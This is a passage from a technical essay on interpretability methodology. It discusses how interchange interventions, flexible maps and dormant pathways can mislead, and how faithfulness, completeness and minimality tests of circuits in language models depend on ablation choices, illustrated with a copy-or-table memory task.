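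The first task was hierarchical equality, using a network with three layers of 16 units. When rotations were used to map the network to the usual two-variable algorithm, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two variables are easier to find early in the network. When the map was a RevNet, which is more flexible, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A finding about where a variable sits can therefore disappear with a more flexible map. Even on an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on a task with only two possible answers.

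The results on indirect object identification are more extreme. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested it on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Untrained models of every size reached an IIA of essentially 100%. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect scores throughout training.

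Random networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still pass the test because IIA measures accuracy only on the patched runs, and the researcher trains the map to make those runs produce the correct outputs. The map has access to the activations, which still contain the names, so it can do the computation that the network doesn't.

An untrained copy of the network is therefore an essential baseline, especially for stored recall. The table from letters to digits enters the weights during training, so an untrained transformer has no $S$ to find. If the search finds states in it that pass as $S$, the map must have learned the table from its own training examples. An untrained network also has no copying heads, but the prompt's letters and digits may still be in its activations, and a flexible map could learn to match them up. In both cases, the relevant measure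 is the amount by which the trained network's IIA exceeds that of the untrained copy under the same kind of map. The researcher should also report how often each network answers correctly without any patch.

Held-out inputs provide a second control. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. Testing on new sentences with the same names had not exposed the problem. For the memory task, holding out random prompts would likewise be too weak a test. The researcher should exclude some letters from the map's training entirely but include all ten digits. If M is excluded, the map cannot have learned in training that M goes with 8, so if it transfers an 8 from a table run for M, the 8 must have come from the network.

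This argument is weaker for context retrieval. The digit after M is in the prompt, so a flexible enough map could learn a general copying rule and apply it to letters it wasn't trained on. Results on held-out letters are therefore stronger evidence for a claim about $S$ than for one about $R$. A claim about $R$ depends more on the untrained baseline and on using a simple map.

### Which maps should count

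The most common way to avoid these problems is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA under linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as it should if the maps were finding something the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they cannot formally justify it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned a little of the task.

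An independent argument for linearity is that every head and MLP block reads the residual stream through a weight matrix, so later components can easily use information that a linear map can separate. But a network might also store a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate, and a linear test would then miss it. Unrestricted maps avoid this problem but find variables whether or not the network uses them, and no principle determines how much flexibility to allow in between. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

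The dilemma may be less serious for single digits. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models arrange numbers along a helix. A helix is curved, but it fits inside a flat space of a few dimensions, so a rotation can isolate it if the researcher gives the variable enough coordinates.

Another approach is to report accuracy and complexity together. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A large probe can memorise the answers, so some researchers measured how well it learned arbitrary labels, and others measured how accuracy rose with its size. Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate was never settled. The trade-off is still informative. Early in the 410-million-parameter model's training, only deeper RevNets reached a perfect IIA, but eventually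 those with only one or two layers did too. The drop in required depth is better evidence than a single high score, because it shows that training made the variable easier to find.

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. If a map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every such implementation *explains* what the network does. In their view, an explanation should also predict behaviour on untested inputs, and ideally after further training. They expect a highly artificial map to fail at this, because nothing ensures that it assigns new inputs to the right values. They cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

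I think this is the right standard for a functional split, but one of the paper's supporting observations is too strong. The paper says that multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn the maps that the theorem promises, but in the experiments this was true of only one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first shape into a variable and does all the comparing later. Its IIA stayed near 50%, and the RevNet fitted the training data well only with just 1,000 examples. RevNets learned excellent maps for the other two algorithms, so we can't rely on misleading maps being hard to find.

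Geiger, Harding and Icard also give an example of why the choice of map matters. In it, a circuit for hierarchical equality has two internal variables. One records whether the first pair of shapes matches, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. The circuit never computes whether the second pair matches. But the values of its two variables determine whether it does, so a suitable re-coding turns the circuit into the standard two-variable algorithm.

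A similar re-coding could create the appearance of two memory systems. Suppose a network does both lookups and keeps the chosen answer in one place and the rejected answer in another:

| | Place 1 (chosen) | Place 2 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy cue, K 7 in the prompt | 7, from the prompt | 3, from the weights |
| Table cue, K 7 in the prompt | 3, from the weights | 7, from the prompt |

A map that swaps the two places whenever the cue is "table" produces one coordinate that always holds the retrieved digit and another that always holds the stored digit. Under this map, the switch model passes every interchange intervention, single or joint. Yet neither place belongs to one kind of memory, because their roles change with the input. No single rotation can perform the swap, since the place to read depends on the cue. If two memory variables appear only under a map that has access to the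 cue, the result supports two lookups but not two sets of components.

### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and a single output. It learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The maps assigned variables directly to groups of units, without rotations or RevNets.

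They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that each unit's activations fitted its gate. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to the network. Under their rules, 56 different logical formulas compute XOR. They tested two of these by hand, and both had perfect IIA. The two algorithms together had 159 perfect alignments with the network after redundant ones were discarded.

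As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

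These totals may overstate the problem. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and only place it in different units, so many of the 159 alignments may differ in ways that don't matter. Joint interventions might also have eliminated some of them. A network that learns one logic gate is also much simpler than a language model, though the researchers reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to explain why.

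Two different algorithms passed the test on the same network, so a perfect score for the switch model doesn't rule out a rival with a single retrieval step. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help much either, since the researchers could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments. The control is to list the rival algorithms, look for interventions on which their predictions differ, as the mixed-cue tests do, and score every rival on those interventions with the same class of maps. If two rivals still tie, the experiment has not decided between them.

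The claim that the two memory functions are separate implies that some of the explanations that pass the test are false, so it isn't enough to show that an explanation predicts and controls the network's behaviour. An engineer who wants to change a model's answers can reasonably accept such an explanation without knowing whether it is unique.

When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. This is mildly encouraging, because a network that has to do more with the same units leaves less room for alternative explanations. Language models also share their components among many tasks, but nobody can count the explanations that remain.

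### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Even a linear map with a perfect score can identify the wrong part of a network. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without affecting the pathway that normally controls it. They called this an interpretability illusion.

A network with three units is enough to see how this happens. Let $r$ be the digit that the prompt pairs with the query letter, and suppose that

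$$h_1 = r, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = r, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network uses $h_3$, which carries the digit. The unit $h_1$ also carries the digit, but the network does not use it. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is zero on every prompt, although changing it would strongly affect the output.

Suppose a search proposes the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the location of $R$. The base has $r = 7$ and the source has $r = 5$. Patching along this direction changes $h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount, half the difference between the two digits, which here is −1. The units become 6, −1 and 7, and the output is $2 \times (-1) + 7 = 5$, as the switch model predicts. The same arithmetic works for any two digits, so the IIA is 100%, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ contributes to the network's normal answer.

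The patch needs both units to succeed. The idle unit $h_1$ carries the digit to insert, and the dormant unit $h_2$ can affect the output. Patching $h_1$ alone does nothing because nothing reads it, and patching $h_2$ alone does nothing because it is zero in both runs.

This could produce a false split. Suppose $h_3$ holds the one-answer model's $Z$, so $h_3$ equals $r$ only under the copy cue. A researcher who searches for $R$ using only copy prompts may find the direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$. If the researcher then searches for $S$ using only table prompts, they may find $h_3$. The two locations don't overlap and both score 100%, so the network seems to have two memory variables when it has one.

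Mixed cues would expose this particular mistake. Suppose a table run has the answer 3 and its prompt contains the pair K 7, and we patch in the supposed $R$ from a run with the pair K 5. The patch again lowers $h_2$ to −1, and the output becomes $-2 + 3 = 1$, whereas the switch model predicts 3 and the one-answer model would predict 5 if the patch had replaced $Z$.

Ablation provides another check, but its result depends on what is ablated. Setting the whole units $h_1$ and $h_2$ to their averages leaves every answer unchanged, which shows that the network doesn't normally need them. Averaging only along the direction between them would disturb $h_2$ again and make the direction look necessary. In a transformer, the equivalent check is to remove the components that write into the proposed subspace, as well as patching the subspace. If removing the components leaves the answers unchanged,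 the subspace's effect may come from a dormant pathway, although self-repair could also explain the result.

Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of distributed alignment search, disputed the charge. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that the reply also argued that a subspace found in this way still lets a researcher predict and manipulate the model. Both points seem fair to me. In the three-unit network, the direction does control the output. But a functional split is a claim about how the model produces its answers when nobody is intervening, and a pathway that is inactive on every ordinary prompt can't contribute to those answers.

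### States that no prompt produces

In both the unused pathway and the theorem, the patch puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself, such as $h_2 = -1$, and the result depends on what the later layers happen to do in that state.

Interchange interventions are supposed to reduce this risk because every value they insert comes from a real run, but the combination of inserted and original values may still be new. Testing a claim about two variables requires joint interventions, which make new combinations more likely because they can mix values from three or more prompts.

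Sometimes a new combination is harmless. In the two-unit network that rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, patching one rotated coordinate of input (0, 1) gave exactly the state that the network reaches on input (1, 1). The copy-or-table task allows a similar check. Suppose the base has the pair K 7, the table cue and the query K, and a patch changes $R$ to 5. An ordinary prompt with the pair K 5 and the same cue and query should also have $R = 5$ and $S = 3$. We call this prompt the patched run's twin.

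The researcher can then compare the patched activations with the twin's. They won't be identical, because other parts of the patched run still carry traces of the 7, but they should be about as close as the activations of two similar prompts usually are. The later heads and MLP blocks should also respond in much the same way. If these later components behave in a way they don't on any natural prompt, the output is weak evidence whether it is right or wrong. Unnatural states can therefore hide a real split as well as create a false one.

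This check cannot replace a fixed class of maps. The theorem's proof lets the researcher choose any unused activation vector that leads to the right answer, and in many cases that vector could be very close to the twin's. The patched state would then look natural, even though the network passed the test only because of the map.

### Algorithms that hold on only some inputs

A test that uses a simple map and natural states can still mislead if its inputs are too narrow. If every prompt lists the queried pair first, a head that always copies the second token will carry the right digit on every run and pass as $R$ with an IIA of 100%, even though it doesn't use the letter to retrieve the digit. When the queried pair is second, the head copies the wrong digit.

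Geiger, Harding and Icard raise this worry about any method that uses training examples to locate a variable, since the variable may exist only on inputs like those examples. They compare it to testing a child on hierarchical equality. A child who succeeds with shapes and faces may have a general notion of sameness, but if the child then fails with arrows that point up or down, we would conclude that the original test had not measured that notion. An equivalent test for the memory task would vary everything that shouldn't matter, such as the order and number of the pairs, the distance between a pair and the query, and the wording of the cue.

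A single average can hide such limits even when the inputs are varied enough. With ten equally common query letters, an IIA of 90% could mean that one intervention in ten fails at random, or that the algorithm is always right for nine letters and always wrong for the tenth, perhaps because heads A and B swap functions on that letter. The researcher should therefore report the IIA separately for each letter and each combination of cues, and look for what the failures have in common.

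If the failures follow a pattern, a researcher can legitimately narrow the claim, for example to say that the network has separate variables for retrieved and stored digits whenever the prompt contains fewer than 20 pairs. But the researcher has to describe the successful inputs by a property that is visible before the intervention, and then confirm the claim on new prompts with that property. Otherwise the researcher could discard the prompts on which the algorithm failed, and any algorithm that ever matched would have an IIA of 100%.

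## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality each establish about a circuit?

An interchange test needs an algorithm to test, but many studies of language models start with only a list of components that seem to produce a behaviour and a rough idea of what each one does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a list, or circuit, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing the task doesn't need.

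Completeness is the most useful of the three criteria for testing a claim that set A copies from the prompt and set B recalls from the weights, because only completeness can show that B also copies from the prompt.

### The circuit behind the criteria

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

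The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the last position, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. The circuit also includes two induction heads. They give later heads the position of the first "John" rather than copying the answer as induction heads usually do, so a head's usual role doesn't determine what it does on a new task.

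To run the circuit by itself, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it. They took the averages from sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but remove the information about which name occurs twice.

These tests left every MLP block intact. In a side experiment, removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks together left the model unable to do the task. The published scores therefore measure the 26 heads plus every MLP block in the model. That is acceptable in a study of heads, but it would ruin a test of stored recall, because the block that holds the table would keep running whether or not the circuit included it.

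### Faithfulness, and the heads it missed

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by

$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

where a small value is good. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

The circuit is therefore sufficient for the task under that ablation, but it may not be necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had attended more to the repeated name.

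New copying explains only part of how the model made up for the removal. GPT-2 small also has two negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. After the removal they lowered it less, and one began to raise it. A smaller negative effect from other heads can therefore partly make up for a lost head.

This is generally called self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this. Estimates of its size also differ. Heimersheim and Nanda's figure of 70% is well below what a 5% drop would suggest.

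Removing heads one at a time can badly mislead even where no head is an obvious spare. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, removed the heads outside their circuit in two adjacent layers of Qwen3-4B. The effects of removing each head alone added up to a loss of 0.01 on their scale, but removing the same heads together caused a loss of 0.36. Removing some of the heads alone had improved the answer, and that improvement disappeared when their neighbours were removed too.

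### Completeness

The discovery of the backup heads led Wang and colleagues to their second criterion. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. The experimenter removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. With $K$ empty, this is the faithfulness test.

A model with two redundant routes shows why the extra cases are needed. Suppose either route can carry the 7 from the prompt to the output under the copy cue in the copy-or-table task. The score is 4 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does.

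| Removed ($K$) | Circuit with route 1 only | Circuit with both routes | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| route 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| route 2 | not in the circuit | 4 | 4 |
| both | not in the circuit | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only route 1 is perfectly faithful. But if we remove route 1 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 4, so the circuit is as incomplete as it could be. The circuit with both routes matches the model in every row.

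A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test in practice, so Wang and colleagues searched for subsets with a large gap in three ways. They drew subsets at random, removed whole groups such as all the name movers, and built subsets one member at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The first two methods found only small gaps. The third found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's full score, and the researchers concede that their circuit fails this hardest version of the test. The subsets with these large gaps mixed heads from several groups and mostly had no clear interpretation.

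A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, which made it more faithful than the circuit with 26 heads. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the full model kept working after removals that broke the simpler circuit. However, the two circuits did about equally badly on the third test, an adversarial search.

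### When a completeness failure implicates the other set

Suppose route 1 is set A, which earlier experiments tied to context retrieval, and route 2 runs through set B, which they tied to stored recall. A is a faithful circuit for copying. Removing A from the full model leaves the copying score at 4, so something outside A can copy. If removing B as well lowers the score to 0, B is the most likely source of the remaining copying, which casts doubt on the claim that B serves only stored recall.

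Of the three criteria, only completeness could have revealed this, because only it involves running the components outside A while parts of A are missing. Faithfulness compares the intact model with A alone, and minimality involves only runs in which everything outside A is ablated.

The second removal needs a control because B might contain a part that all copying depends on, such as an early block that prepares the query letter. Removing B would then break a copying route that lies elsewhere. The experimenter can check by removing B while A is intact. If copying survives, A's route doesn't depend on B, although a third route still might. Removing other sets of the same size shows whether the damage is specific to B.

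The backup name movers did little of the copying until the name movers were removed. As with a dormant pathway, this kind of completeness failure shows that B can copy, but not that it does so on ordinary prompts.

Path patching, Wang and colleagues' main technique, can measure how much B already writes towards the copied answer in the intact model. It replaces a head's output with the output from another prompt, but only along the head's direct route to the logits, and keeps the other heads at their original values. The two sets may still divide the work in normal operation, with B as a spare, if B writes towards that answer only after A is removed, but not if it does so all along.

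Small gaps support completeness only for the subsets tested, because a large gap on any other subset would refute it. Wang and colleagues would have called their circuit complete if they had run only their first two searches.

### A weaker test under the same name

Some papers use "completeness" in a simpler sense. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to mean necessity, which it tests by keeping only the components outside the circuit and checking that accuracy falls close to zero. This is the single case $K = C$ of Wang and colleagues' criterion, and a circuit can pass it while failing the full criterion.

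Suppose copying takes two steps. A finder locates the pair K 7, and a copier then brings the 7 to the output. A contains one finder and one copier. B contains a spare copier, which works only if the finder has located the pair.

| Removed from both | A alone | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| the finder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's copier | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| all of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

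The third row shows that B contains a spare copier. The simpler test uses only the last row, where performance collapses, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that nothing outside A can copy. The arrangement is realistic, since a backup name mover presumably needs the same signal about the repeated name that the ordinary name movers use.

A collapse can also be an artefact of the ablation. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that removing the circuit for indirect object identification did more damage than removing the whole model, as did removing a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one. This happened when they took replacement values from a matched prompt with the key words changed, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

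### Minimality and its grades

Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other components in the circuit such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In words, $v$ must matter at least once, possibly after other parts have gone. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the model with two routes, removing route 1 from the circuit changes nothing, but once route 2 is missing, removing route 1 takes the score from 4 to 0. Both routes therefore count as needed. In GPT-2 small, each of the 26 heads had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$. That is a low bar, about 0.04 on a scale where the model scores 3.56.

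Other definitions are stricter, and they treat spares differently. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, first fix a condition for a circuit to count as faithful and then distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example is a small network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

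The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six nodes. Any value XORed with itself is 0, so most of the terms cancel and the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes is always $x_2$.

| Grade | Requirement, for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
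| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $v_1$ |

In the second row, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. An experimenter who tests the nodes one at a time would call all three essential, even though $v_2$ and $v_3$ only cancel each other. Language models may contain something similar where one head promotes an answer and another suppresses it.

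Redundancy leads to the opposite error. The circuit with both copying routes fails even the weakest grade of minimality, since removing either route leaves it faithful. A search that aims for one of these grades will discard one route and return a circuit that is incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense. In a greedy search, which drops each part in turn if the rest is still faithful, the order of the parts determines which route remains. If B contains a spare copier, a search for the smallest copying circuit will tend to leave it out, and A and B will look more functionally separate than they are.

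Hadad and colleagues' main contribution is to prove such properties, which earlier work tested by sampling. Their method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and gives both to a verifier, a program that either proves a bound on a network's outputs or fails to. It can certify that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region. A second version guarantees this for every value that the components outside the circuit can take on inputs from such a region. A search then tries removing each remaining component and repeats until no single removal passes the check. This search provably ends with a locally minimal circuit, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of components. A binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs only a logarithmic number of checks.

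The experiments used image models, where circuits found by ordinary sampling lost their faithfulness under tiny changes to the input. A continuous region of inputs applies more naturally to image pixels than to text, where even the nearest different prompt differs by a word. The proofs also cover only faithfulness and size, so a certified circuit may still omit a backup component.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

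$F(C)$ depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the circuit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices that go into an ablation, including what to replace the missing activations with, whether to treat each token position separately, and whether to cut whole components or only particular connections between them, called edges. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

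When they varied the ablation method, the score for the circuit of Wang and colleagues did not stay at 87%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating components. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, which uses edges and specific positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model does.

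A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% of the performance. If the percentage is calculated for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. They also found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

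Part of the variation is legitimate, because different ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them by the ablation the methods used.

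Suppose a researcher tests a circuit for stored recall on the table cue with the query K, and takes the replacement values from reference prompts that list different pairs but have the same cue and query. The MLP block that holds the table writes a 3 on all of those prompts, so its average output is also a 3, and replacing the block's output with that average restores the answer. Even an empty circuit would pass this test. The reference prompts have to vary the query letter, because an ablation removes only the information that varies among them.

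Researchers also choose the cutoff for calling a circuit faithful. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts the edges needed for indirect object identification in two models, a standard one and one trained on inputs designed to cause errors (adversarial training).

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
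|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the standard model seems to have the smaller circuit, but at 95% it needs eight times as many edges as the other model. The paper does not count a subgraph below 85% as a circuit. Two researchers with different cutoffs could disagree by a factor of 16 about how much of the standard model is involved, and so about how much of it is left for a second function.

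### Tests against chance

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests, each with a definite condition under which a circuit fails.

Their equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the full model on a prompt. This should happen about half the time if the two are equivalent, and the researchers accepted anything from 40% to 60%. Their independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still depend statistically on the full model's scores. They should not if the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task. For minimality, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the added edges at a time, and recorded how much the score changed. An edge of the circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score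 no more than removing an added edge usually does.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two that had been built into a network by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for induction, the copying mechanism of the running example, passed independence and minimality but not equivalence. A circuit that completes the documentation of computer code passed only minimality. The circuits for indirect object identification and for later years, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. They could cut about 20% of the edges from the indirect object identification circuit and about half from the later-years circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

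Shi and colleagues test minimality differently from Wang and colleagues, so their results don't contradict each other, although they seem to. Shi and colleagues remove one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so an edge that serves only a backup head will look useless. Wang and colleagues would first have removed the heads that the backup head replaces.

The failures are more informative than the passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no difference, and a noisy experiment may miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest would pass.

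They also compared the circuits with random ones. The two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so these two are certainly not arbitrary. Beating random circuits of the *same* size is much easier. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the researchers drew 100 random sets of edges for each of 75 circuits, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets. A claim that A is "the" copying circuit should therefore rest on more than beating random circuits of the same size.

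### A retrieval circuit of many weak heads

Gao and Gao's circuit is a recent attempt to apply all three criteria to context retrieval. The prompt contains up to a dozen short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model has to label a new sentence. It cannot have learned what "foo" means here during training, so it must use the prompt. In their account, middle-layer heads write each sentence's class into the position of its label. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers then compare the new sentence's class with those records and copy the matching labels. About two dozen "brake" heads write against the most recent label.

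They scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of one nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. To test faithfulness, they kept 67 named heads and the late MLP blocks at the last position and replaced the output of every other head there. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the records but not how it writes them.

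The result depended on the replacement values. With averages over ordinary text, the circuit's margin for one kind of label fell from 1.13 to −0.79. A random set of heads gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The circuit did about as badly as these alternatives because the replacement values had pushed the later layers into a state far from normal. With averages over matching prompts, the test could again distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones.

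The results also depend on what counts as a "matching" replacement. In the first version, the replacement for a prompt sometimes came from the same prompt with a different pair of labels. Correcting this moved one score from 0.49 nats above the intact model's to 0.28 nats below it.

With the corrected reference and 12 more heads, the circuit kept 0.67 nats of the model's 1.14-nat margin, while a random set of heads kept 0.16. A further search expanded the circuit to 189 heads, and its margin when run alone was 1.26 nats larger than the intact model's. Gao and Gao call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads in those layers no longer hurts performance. By the formula of Wang and colleagues, however, it is less faithful than the smaller circuit, whose margin differed from the intact model's by only 0.47 nats. The 1.26-nat difference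 is also larger than the model's whole margin. On balance, the heads still outside the circuit reduce the margin. They contribute to the model's actual answer, so a faithful account would include them.

The circuit does not meet a strict standard of minimality. Removing any single head reduced performance by at most 0.14 nats, and removing any single reader reduced it by at most 0.09. Removing twenty readers together reduced it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had no effect. Gao and Gao attribute this to limited output strength, since no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer and a margin of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven heads. They did not run Wang and colleagues' conditional test, under which many of the readers might well have qualified as necessary.

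These readers are only partly redundant. When the researchers removed 17 of the twenty, the margin fell by 0.89. Quadrupling the output of the other three reduced that drop only to 0.46, so the 17 had contributed something that the three could not. An experimenter who compiled set A by removing heads one at a time would find almost nothing in such a model. Heads have to be removed in groups, and the effect compared with that of removing random groups from the same layers.

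### One circuit, one task

Suppose circuit A passes all three tests on copy prompts and circuit B passes all three on table prompts. Each result concerns one circuit on one task, so neither is a comparison of what A and B do.

In the arrangement with one mechanism and two routes, the copying circuit and the table circuit are each faithful, complete and minimal for their own task, but the same head retrieves the information in both. The researcher would notice the shared head when comparing the lists of components in the two circuits.

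Comparing the lists is not always enough. In Hadad and colleagues' network, the circuits $v_2, v_4$ and $v_3, v_5$ have no node in common but carry out exactly the same computation, $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$. Both are faithful and subset-minimal. Both are also complete in Wang and colleagues' sense if a removed node counts as 0, because removing a node changes the XOR of the circuit and of the full network in the same way, so the two stay equal whatever $K$ is. Completeness exposed the second copying route because the model could fall back on it, but this network never falls back on the duplicate pair, so the test does not reveal it.

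## Does low overlap between two circuits show that they do different things?

Hadad and colleagues' network is an invented example, but trained language models also seem to contain circuits with different parts that do the same job. In 2026, several researchers repeatedly searched a model for the circuit behind a single behaviour and got a noticeably different set of connections each time. So if the copying circuit and the table circuit share only a third of their connections, that alone doesn't show that the model has two memory functions.

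### Overlap and transfer

Structural overlap measures how many parts two circuits share. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the edges of circuits A and B, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have 150 different edges between them, so their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes the procedure. To test circuit B on task A, the experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt for task A, but only the edges in B carry their normal signals. All other edges carry signals from a corrupted version of the prompt. The result is

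$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_B(x_A) - m(\tilde{x}_A)}{m(x_A) - m(\tilde{x}_A)},$$

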